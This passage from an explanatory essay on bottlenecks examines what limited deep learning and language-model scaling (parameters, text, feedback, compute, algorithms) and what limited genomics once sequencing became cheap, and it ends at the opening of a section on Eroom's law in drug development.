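Residual connections are the clearest case of a single limit, because adding them changed almost nothing else, and neither longer training nor more layers had worked without them. AlexNet and the 300 million images look more like the CES formula with σ between 0 and 1, where more of any one input helps a little and more of all of them helps much more. In such cases, an input can pass the one-change test without being the only bottleneck. The order of events also mixes different tasks, since the transformer removed a limit that recurrent networks had in translation, while image networks could already process all parts of a picture at once.

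Researchers' beliefs may also have held deep learning back. Nvidia released its general programming language for GPUs in 2007, and the first ImageNet contest took place in 2010, but no neural network won until 2012. In a prologue to the 2017 edition of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had rejected work by Yann LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They add that many researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks could not learn from random initial weights, when the networks had actually lacked enough data and computing power. Such beliefs resemble Goldratt's policy constraints, though this account comes from researchers whose own approach succeeded. One of them, Hinton, had introduced a layer-by-layer method in 2006 to avoid starting from random weights.

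## What has limited AI models since 2018?

Since 2018 developers have built language models in two stages. In pretraining, a transformer learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers use demonstrations, ratings or automatically marked tasks to turn the result into a useful assistant. Pretraining needs parameters (also called weights), text and computing power (compute). By 2020 researchers had formulas for how much each of these helps, so they could calculate which one was limiting a model, but at first they identified the wrong one.

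### Too many parameters, too little text

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that comes next. The loss fell in a regular pattern as they added parameters, text or compute, provided the other two were not in short supply. For example, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws. The team concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

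Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training more than 400 models. They described the loss L with the formula

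L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a limited model, and the third is the penalty for having limited text. The team estimated the constants from its results and found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Ten times as much compute should therefore go into about 3.2 times as much of each.

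As a test, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla's smaller size also made it cheaper to run. Small changes to the training method may have contributed to the result, but the main difference was how the team divided the compute between model size and training data.

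Kaplan and colleagues got the rule for allocating compute wrong, partly because many of their models were very small and partly because they used the same training schedule for every amount of text. Text was not scarce at the time, since the Chinchilla team could easily find four to five times as much. The limit was the mistaken rule, much like Goldratt's policy constraints, and developers could remove it without buying anything.

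### Dividing Gopher's compute

The formula also shows how far Gopher was from the best division. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann and colleagues had published inaccurate constants because their fitting program stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart and estimated the constants again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

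Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the compute for N parameters and D tokens is C = 6ND. Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10^23 operations, so ND must equal 9.6 × 10^22. The loss is lowest when shifting a little compute between parameters and text no longer reduces it, which happens when α times the parameter penalty equals β times the text penalty. Solving these two conditions gives 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to Chinchilla.

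| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for limited parameters | Penalty for limited text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 0.126 | 0.048 | 1.991 |

All three rows use the same compute. For the model in the first row, which is Gopher's size, unlimited parameters would lower the loss by only 0.050, while unlimited text would lower it by 0.126. The losses in the three rows differ little, but each further reduction takes a lot of compute. A developer who divided compute well between parameters and text could match the first row's loss with about half the compute.

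Parameters and text are complements in this formula. Because α and β are both about 0.35, the formula behaves like the CES formula with σ at about 0.74. Adding only parameters therefore stops helping once the text penalty makes up most of what remains.

### How much text is there?

After Chinchilla, developers who wanted larger models also needed much more text. The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. It estimated that the part of the web that search engines cover held about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

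Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that four passes through one collection are roughly as good as one pass through a collection four times the size. Further passes help less and less, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition could increase the effective stock of text at most fivefold.

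After both adjustments, *Will we run out of data*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Training sets that start at 10 trillion tokens and grow 2.4-fold a year reach 300 trillion in just under four years, so the study's median date for using the whole stock is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date depends little on the size of the stock, because ten times as much text would last only 2.6 years longer.

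An earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022), forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026, which was too early. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than hand-picked collections, which greatly enlarged the supply of good text. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still uses 2028 as the date after which internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

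Companies may also use up the stock of text faster than Chinchilla's proportions imply. Smaller models cost less to run, so companies can save money overall by training them on far more text than would make the best use of the training budget alone.

### Better text and synthetic text

Filtering training text has brought large gains. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical model design and a typical public text collection from each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on every combination, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design had the effect of only 3.7 times as much.

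The newer collections are larger, and their makers select text more cleverly, for example by training a program to predict which pages will improve a model. But most are drawn from the same archive of web pages, so this kind of progress will eventually run out. Patel and Han also suspect that selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

Synthetic data, which AI models write, could add to the stock. Patel and Han, who did not test how well it works, say that leading companies use it widely. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text, and that mixtures containing some human text often work better than synthetic text alone. It is therefore unclear how far synthetic data can extend the 300 trillion tokens.

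### Feedback becomes the scarce input

A pretrained model continues text plausibly, which is different from answering a question helpfully. Developers first used human ratings to teach models to give helpful answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT study (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with such feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger.

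Ratings are slow to collect, however, and few raters can judge a difficult proof or a long program. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers relied increasingly on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can check. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. For coding tasks, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. Models trained this way learn to reason at length before they answer. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to such reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

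This method needs a steady supply of training environments. An environment consists of a task, the software the model may use and an automatic check of the result. A model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, because training reinforces the successful attempts over the failed ones. As models improve, some environments become too easy to learn from, and developers have to build harder ones.

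Reinforcement learning also requires a wide range of environments because, according to Forethought, what models learn from it still carries over only partly to other kinds of work. A model that is good at coding may not be good at financial modelling, for instance, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The company Mechanize builds difficult coding environments from existing software. Automatic checks are much harder to build where success depends on a slow experiment, as it often does in biology.

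Reasoning also increased the demand for compute at answer time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its scores on mathematics tests rise roughly with the logarithm of that number, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute because the model has to write out every attempt. In both cases, memory bandwidth often limits how fast the model can generate tokens.

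### Chips, electricity and permission to build

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate it would rise about 3,000-fold in five years. The world's total AI chip capacity is growing more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year, or 390-fold in five years, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). To stay on trend for five years, the largest run would have to use about eight times its current share of the world's chips, or last longer.

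Companies have some room to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research compute on these runs and most of the rest on experiments. But increasing that share eightfold would leave little for experiments. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory also makes it harder to speed up chip production.

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that electricity would be the tightest limit on AI training by 2030, followed by chips, but that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would still be possible. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the whole stock of web text is enough for a run of only about 5 × 10^28 operations, but Epoch AI assumed that models would also train on images and video.

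So far, chips and electricity have not stopped the growth in capacity, which still doubles about every seven months. Doubts about larger pretraining runs came first. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes reports in late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough out of these runs. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 disappointed many people, which seemed to confirm the reports. Reinforcement learning then kept progress going. Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether the largest runs are still on the path Epoch AI expected.

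Local opposition can stop a data centre even when the chips and money are available. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. A company can look for another site, but it then needs new permits and a new grid connection. Capacity has kept growing despite these cancellations, so they have probably done more to raise costs and cause delays than to limit total capacity.

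### Did better algorithms need more compute?

Better algorithms (model designs and training methods) let developers get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Algorithms therefore seem to be a separate source of progress that would have continued even if compute had not grown.

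Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older methods and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older recurrent network called an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

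The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 29 times as much compute to reach a fairly low loss. Extending the trend gives a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels, even for transformers that still followed Kaplan's advice on size. Chinchilla's better division of compute, which also matters more for large models, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total of about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of its logarithm.

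These figures are rough. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are a long extrapolation, and the total differs from Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better LSTM settings might also reduce the transformer's advantage. Still, that advantage grew within the experiments themselves. A developer who had kept using the small computers of 2012 would have gained much less from the transformer than one who kept buying larger ones.

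The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts model each year, adding compute but making no new discoveries. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but it does not grow when compared with ordinary transformers, because the models are always about twice as efficient as those.

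Later studies also give compute a large role. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. It also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Some of the remaining gain may come from training text, as Patel and Han's experiment suggests. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

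Efficiency figures can also understate what new designs achieved. Patel and Han point out that many of these designs kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Such a design may save no compute in a small model, but without it a developer could not have used the extra chips.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another reason so many improvements work best at large scale. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so researchers had reason to look for methods that would use it. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that work well on small budgets, and perhaps found them. This resembles Coey's argument that inventors aim at the bottleneck. Their explanation is hard to test on the history of language models, because compute grew throughout.

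## What limited genomics once sequencing was cheap?

Developers of language models increased training text, computing power and model size together, so it is hard to tell what each contributed. Genomics comes closer to a test of changing just one input. The cost of sequencing DNA, or reading the order of its chemical letters, fell more than 150,000-fold in two decades, while doctors' ability to interpret those letters improved much more slowly.

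### From $95 million to a few hundred dollars

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) recorded the cost of sequencing at the centres it funded. Wetterstrand and LoTempio (2026) give the figures in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Date | Cost per million letters | Estimated cost per human genome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | $7.1 million |
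| October 2008 | $3.81 | $343,000 |
| October 2011 | $0.09 | $7,700 |
| October 2015 | $0.014 | $1,200 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | $562 |

These are estimates for a genome of three billion letters. For much of the period the centres were mainly sequencing other species or parts of genomes, and NHGRI calculated what a human genome would have cost at the same rates. Komadina puts the 2022 cost at $525 in *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. If costs had only halved every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, a genome would still have cost about $74,000.

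Until 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, in which each DNA fragment travels through a thin glass tube. The next generation of machines attached millions of fragments to a surface, added dyed letters to them all at once and photographed the colours. The cost per million letters fell about 100-fold in a year, but the cost of a genome fell only 21-fold because the new machines read much shorter fragments and had to cover each part of the genome 30 times instead of six. Costs fell sharply again in 2015, when centres began running many machines side by side with almost the same chemistry.

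Manufacturers have since advertised lower prices. Illumina claimed a $200 genome by 2024, according to Front Line Genomics, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. Such prices usually cover only the supplies for a machine running at full capacity, whereas NHGRI included labour, equipment and overheads.

### The first shift, to storage and alignment

Shorter fragments moved part of the work from the laboratory to the computer. Covering a human genome 30 times in fragments of 150 letters produces 600 million fragments. Software has to align them, which means finding where each one belongs by comparing it with a reference genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment". The price doesn't include the reference genome, which earlier projects had assembled at great expense.

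The pieces of sequenced DNA take up 180 gigabytes before compression, with one byte for each letter and another for its estimated reliability. Lincoln Stein warned in *The case for cloud computing in genome informatics* (2010) that the amount of sequencing a dollar could buy was doubling every five months, while the amount of disk storage it could buy was doubling every 14 months. If those trends continued, storing a letter of DNA would soon cost more than reading it.

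Laboratories eased the shortage of storage and computing power with existing methods. They rented storage and processors, compressed their files, and for many purposes kept only the differences between a person's DNA and the reference genome. NHGRI leaves alignment and interpretation out of its cost per genome, so its figures don't measure how much of the total cost moved to these later steps.

### Why reading a genome is not understanding it

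*Congenital hearing loss* notes that a person's genome differs from the reference at three to four million places, and that only a small minority of these variants cause a single-gene disease. Geneticists can dismiss most of them because they are common, and a variant that many healthy adults carry cannot be enough to cause a severe childhood disease. Some rare variants are also easy to judge, such as those that cut a protein short and so usually disable it. The hardest to judge are often missense variants, which replace one building block of a protein with another and may ruin the protein or make no difference.

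Statistics are little help in judging whether a very rare variant causes disease. Suppose one person in 100,000 carries a variant that might raise the risk of a disease fivefold, and the disease affects 1 percent of people. A study of a million people would include about ten carriers. Researchers would expect 0.1 cases among them if the variant were harmless and 0.5 if it raised the risk, so they would probably see none either way. With 100 million people they would expect 10 cases or 50, a clear difference, but no study is that large.

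Sequencing more people also reveals more variants that nobody has seen before. ClinVar, a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, collects laboratories' reports on variants and disease. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, report that it holds over four million different variants and that 78 percent of them have been reported by only one laboratory. Most have probably been found in only one person.

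### How one variant ends up uncertain

Many laboratories classify genetic variants using rules from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) sets out five classes: pathogenic (harmful), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. It also grades each kind of evidence by its strength.

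Sean Tavtigian and colleagues later turned these grades into points. Supporting evidence is worth one point, moderate evidence two, strong evidence four and very strong evidence eight. Evidence that a variant is harmless counts as negative points. The system starts from a 10 percent chance that the variant is harmful, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08:

odds that the variant is harmful = 1/9 × 2.08^points

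| Total points | Chance that the variant is harmful | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Over 99% | Pathogenic |
| 6 to 9 | 90 to 99% | Likely pathogenic |
| 0 to 5 | 10 to 81% | Uncertain significance |
| −1 or lower | 5% or less | Likely benign or benign |

Suppose a woman with breast cancer has a missense variant in a gene known to affect breast cancer risk. The laboratory might proceed as follows.

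1. It looks for the variant in databases of the general population and finds no one who carries it. This earns one point and raises the chance of harm from 10 to 19 percent. It earns no more because most rare variants are harmless.
2. A computer program predicts that the variant damages the protein. At moderate strength this adds two points, for a total of three and a chance of 50 percent.
3. The woman's sister also has breast cancer and carries the variant. Sisters share such a variant half the time by chance, so this at most doubles the odds, which falls just short of a point.
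4. The laboratory finds no other patients with the variant and no experiments on it, so it adds nothing more.

The variant ends with three points and even odds of being harmful, so the laboratory reports it as uncertain. Doctors should not use such a result to make a diagnosis or choose a treatment. A reliable experiment could provide strong evidence either way. Showing that the protein was damaged would raise the total to seven and make the variant likely pathogenic, while showing that it worked normally would lower the total to −1 and make the variant likely benign. Sequencing the woman's genome again would not change the total, so by the shadow-price test the experiment is the bottleneck.

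### How many variants are uncertain?

ClinVar listed 2,257,292 variants of uncertain significance on 7 April 2026 (Kitsoulis, Paschou and colleagues, *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance through integrated data aggregation*). That is roughly half of the archive. The share is over 90 percent for missense variants in about 4,000 disease genes (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*).

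The share of variants whose effect is uncertain also depends on the gene. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* gives ClinVar counts for three genes that affect cholesterol. About 24 percent of the variants in LDLR are uncertain, compared with 39 percent in APOB and 50 percent in PCSK9.

The backlog of uncertain variants has grown along with the ClinVar archive. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* compares the entries for 24 genes in March 2022 and March 2024. Uncertain variants rose by 52 percent, or almost 35,000, while harmful ones rose by 43 percent and harmless ones by 65 percent, so the uncertain share stayed at about 77 percent. The study counted a variant as harmful only if two laboratories or an expert panel had said so, which makes the uncertain share look larger, but it applied the same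 rule in both years.

### Testing thousands of variants at once

Laboratories used to test variants one at a time, usually after finding one in a patient. In 2018 Gregory Findlay and colleagues tested almost every possible single-letter change in the most important parts of BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. They used human cells that have only one copy of each chromosome and die without working BRCA1. They gave different cells different variants with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, grew the cells together, and sequenced the mixture at two time points. Variants that had become rarer by the second time point had broken the gene.

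This method, saturation genome editing, gave results for 3,893 variants, or 96.5 percent of the possible single-letter changes in 13 sections of the BRCA1 gene. More than 400 missense variants stopped the gene from working. About 300 variants reduced how much of the gene's product the cell made, an effect that is easy to miss from the genetic code alone. The results agreed almost perfectly with what clinicians already knew about the gene's variants. *Reducing uncertainty in genetic testing with Saturation Genome Editing* (Dace and Findlay, 2022) describes how laboratories have since used the data to interpret patients' results.

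The method counts variants by sequencing, so it became practical only because sequencing was cheap. Removing the first bottleneck therefore helped with the next. Other groups have applied the method to more genes. *Saturation genome editing of BARD1 resolves VUS* (Woo, Casadei and colleagues, 2025) tested 8,818 single-letter changes in BARD1, another gene linked to breast cancer. The significance of 98 percent of BARD1 missense variants was uncertain, and only 13 percent of the missense variants made the gene stop working.

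Tejura and colleagues combined their own experiments with published ones to cover 40 genes. Some experiments used saturation editing. Others attached a fluorescent protein to the protein under study, so cells glowed less if a variant made the protein break down. The team then classified variants using experiments and computer predictions, without any information about patients or families. Of 16,115 uncertain variants, 69 percent became benign or likely benign and 6 percent became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The team also classified 62 percent of about 90,000 possible variants that nobody has yet reported in a person, so a future patient who has one could get an answer at once.

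To check the method, the researchers applied it to variants that ClinVar already classed as harmful or harmless. It gave the opposite answer for 67 of 10,228 variants, an error rate of 0.66 percent. But 62 of the 67 were variants that ClinVar classed as harmful and the method classed as harmless, which is the more dangerous mistake. About 5 percent of the variants newly classed as benign had only a single point of evidence, and evidence that weak would miss about 40 percent of harmful variants. The points system allows this because "likely benign" requires only one negative point, whereas "likely pathogenic" requires six positive ones.

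Experiments can also contradict each other. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2*, compared a study in human cells with one in mouse stem cells and found conflicting results for 1,052 of 6,208 variants, or 17 percent. Some variants have an intermediate effect, and more tests of this kind will not give a yes-or-no answer about them. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* examined 42 partly working variants that ClinVar listed as uncertain. Even with both experimental and clinical evidence, the researchers could not classify 24 of them.

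The larger difficulty is that most uncertain variants remain unresolved. The 12,135 variants that Tejura and colleagues resolved are about half a percent of the uncertain variants in ClinVar, and their 40 genes are about 1 percent of known disease genes. Researchers cannot repeat one experiment for the rest, because genes fail in different ways. When the team ran three kinds of test on known harmful variants in 30 genes, 40 percent of the genes showed a problem in only one of the tests, and a third showed none in any. In 2020 NHGRI predicted that the term "variant of uncertain significance" would be obsolete by 2030, but that will not happen at the present rate of about 40 genes in eight years.

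### What AI predictions add

A computer program can score every possible variant in a few days. AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, scored all 71 million possible missense variants in human proteins. It classified 32 percent as likely harmful, 57 percent as likely harmless, and 11 percent as uncertain. DeepMind adapted AlphaMissense from its program for predicting protein structures and trained it to separate variants that are common in humans and other primates, and therefore probably harmless, from variants that nobody had observed.

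Other models cover the roughly 98 percent of the genome that does not code for proteins. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and collaborators released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from many species to predict the next letter in a sequence. A variant is more likely to be harmful if it makes the sequence much less probable under the model. DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters at once and predicts properties such as the activity of nearby genes. To judge a variant, researchers run the model with and without it and compare the predictions. In DeepMind's own tests in 2025, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models in 24 of 26 comparisons. Illumina's *Introducing SpliceAI2* describes a newer model for splicing, the step in which cells cut and rejoin a gene's RNA copy, and reports that it beats the alternatives on every measure the company tried.

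Yet a prediction alone is rarely enough to classify a variant under the clinical rules. The 2015 rules treated predictions as supporting evidence, worth one point. Vikas Pejaver and colleagues showed in 2022 that the most extreme scores from the best programs justify up to four. Four points raise the chance that a variant is harmful to about 68 percent. Adding a point because the variant is missing from population databases raises it to 81 percent, which still leaves the variant classified as uncertain. In Tejura and colleagues' study, every variant reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic had experimental evidence, while 8 percent of those reclassified as benign or likely benign were reclassified on predictions alone.

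One good reason for this caution is that a program can be right on average but wrong for a particular gene. REVEL, a widely used predictor, gives high scores to variants throughout the gene MSH2, so a cut-off that works for most genes makes some harmless MSH2 variants look harmful. Researchers can correct this if they know enough harmful and harmless variants in the gene, but only eight of the 40 genes had enough. Known harmful variants are even scarcer outside the protein-coding parts of the genome. AlphaGenome may correctly predict that a variant halves a gene's activity, but doctors also need to know whether half is enough to keep a person healthy.

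Circular training data can also make predictors look more accurate than they are. Dominik Grimm and colleagues described two forms of this problem in 2015. In the first, the same variants appear in both the training and the test data, so the program is tested on examples it was trained on. In the second, nearly all the known variants in some genes are harmful and nearly all those in others are harmless, so a program could score well by recognising the gene alone.

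A third form comes from the test labels. Laboratories use predictors when they classify variants for ClinVar, so testing a predictor against ClinVar partly compares it with itself. To avoid this, Tejura and colleagues ran a second check on variants that experts could classify without experiments or predictions. The error rate of their method rose from 0.66 to 2.23 percent. The second check is fairer, although only 194 variants were suitable for it, so the higher figure comes from a handful of errors.

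AlphaMissense avoids part of the problem because it was not trained on clinical labels. However, its training did use variant frequencies, so a laboratory that gives a variant a point for rarity and more points for its AlphaMissense score may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

### Ancestry, shared data and expert time

Uncertain variants are more common in patients whose ancestry is under-represented in genetic databases. A variant may be common and harmless in one part of the world, but a laboratory cannot know this if few people from there have been sequenced. More sequencing would still directly help these patients. Experiments on cells also help, because they work equally well whatever the patient's ancestry.

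Some of the missing evidence for classifying variants already exists in places where laboratories do not look. In a poster, Kitsoulis and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the interpretation software VarSome, report that the software can reclassify 64 percent of ClinVar's uncertain variants by combining more than 150 databases. About 96 percent of the reclassified variants they analysed became benign or likely benign. The company was evaluating its own product, and the poster does not give an error rate. The 64 percent figure is still high enough to suggest that too little data sharing, as well as too few experiments, limits progress.

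Laboratories can also disagree about the same evidence. In *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, 2016), the laboratories fully agreed on only 34 percent of 97 variants, though they could resolve most differences by discussing them and sharing data. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a largely US-funded project, organises experts to settle such cases. In April 2026 it had about 2,800 members but only 40 fully approved panels for classifying variants (Riggs, 2026, *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*). Its current funding ran only through 2026.

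Patients then need someone to explain the result. About a third of multi-gene test reports include an uncertain variant, and Mighton and colleagues write that wider testing has put more strain on laboratories and clinicians. Genetic counsellors may have to arrange tests of the patient's RNA, parents or other relatives. When laboratories later reclassify uncertain variants, 75 to 95 percent move towards benign, so most of this work does not find the cause of a disease.

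One response is to spend less time on the least promising variants. This is like Goldratt's second step, in which staff discard flawed samples before those samples use up a run. Mighton and colleagues recommend that laboratories generally not report uncertain variants to people without symptoms. New ACMG standards will divide uncertain variants into low, middle and high groups, and one laboratory already leaves the low group out of its reports on hereditary cancer. In a survey by Mighton and colleagues, patients and their representatives generally wanted laboratories to report uncertain variants in more situations than professionals did.

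Policy may also be part of the limit. A researcher interviewed in The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification* says many variants remain classified as uncertain even though the evidence already exceeds the 90 percent confidence that the classification rules aim for. Looser rules would give more patients an answer, but some people would have unnecessary surgery and others would wrongly believe they were safe.

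### Old results and the price of an answer

The classification of a genetic variant can change years after the test, and the patient may never hear about it. *Assessment of factors driving disparities in clinical uncertainty* compared classifications in patients' health records with the latest ones in ClinVar and found weaknesses in how health systems pass on the changes. Someone has to notice the new classification, find the patient and explain what it means. Insurers often pay for a test but not for later reviews of its result.

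Reanalysing existing sequence data can be worthwhile. *Diagnostic Yield and Genotype–Phenotype Overlap in Pediatric Autism Spectrum Disorder Patients* describes 60 children with autism whose protein-coding DNA a laboratory had already sequenced. Researchers reanalysed the data with different software and more detailed clinical information, and the number of children with a diagnosis rose from five to nine. This is a small but direct test of better interpretation, since the sequence data stayed the same. The number with only uncertain findings also rose, from 30 to 34.

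Current prices suggest that cheaper sequencing can now save little. Human Longevity (2026) advertised a clinical-grade genome for $599 in August 2026. If sequencing accounted for $60 of that, making it free would cut the price by only 10 percent. The company may pay more than $60 for sequencing, and the rest of the price covers overheads and profit as well as interpretation. But as in Amdahl's law, the saving cannot exceed sequencing's share of the total, and that share is even smaller for a patient who also needs counselling and tests of relatives.

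### What cheap sequencing delivered at once

In some fields, cheap sequencing brought benefits quickly because nobody had to interpret rare variants.

Prenatal testing is one example. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta. If the fetus has Down's syndrome, which comes from an extra copy of chromosome 21, slightly more of the fragments than usual come from that chromosome. The laboratory only has to sequence many fragments and count how many come from each chromosome. In Mary Norton and colleagues' 2015 study of almost 16,000 pregnancies, this test found all 38 cases of Down's syndrome, while standard screening found 30. It gave false alarms in 0.06 percent of the other pregnancies, compared with 5.4 percent for standard screening.

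Researchers who track infections can often tell which cases belong to the same outbreak by comparing sequences, without knowing what each mutation does. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and within days Moderna had chosen the sequence for its vaccine, although the clinical trials took most of the year. In cancer care, the same mutations recur in thousands of tumours, so doctors can learn what a mutation means from earlier patients, and they have drugs that target some of these mutations.

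Rare diseases fall between these cases and the woman with the uncertain variant. When sequencing is cheap, a laboratory can sequence a sick child and both parents. A healthy child typically has only one or two new mutations in the protein-coding part of the genome, so a new mutation in a gene that fits the child's symptoms stands out. Under the 2015 rules, a confirmed new mutation in a child with no family history of the disease is strong evidence, worth four points. That would have moved the variant in the example above from uncertain to likely pathogenic. More sequencing can therefore replace some of the missing experiments, so the elasticity of substitution between sequencing and experiments is above zero.

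Caroline Wright and colleagues reported in 2023 on 13,449 British and Irish families in which a child had a severe developmental disorder that doctors had been unable to explain. Sequencing led to a diagnosis in about 41 percent of the families. Another 22 percent had a variant of uncertain effect in a gene that researchers had already linked to such disorders.

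## Does faster discovery bring faster medicines?

A family that learns which gene caused a child's disorder often still has no drug to treat it. To develop one, researchers need a target (usually a protein involved in the disease), a molecule that acts on it, tests in cells and animals, and then trials in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials measure its effect in more patients. Researchers have become much faster at the early steps, yet a new medicine costs far more to develop than it did in 1950.

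### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a hundredfold fall over 60 years. They named the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

The tools of drug research improved greatly over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year after the 1980s and 1990s as before. The cost of screening (testing a large collection of molecules against a protein) fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. If either step had been the main bottleneck, new drugs should have become cheaper.

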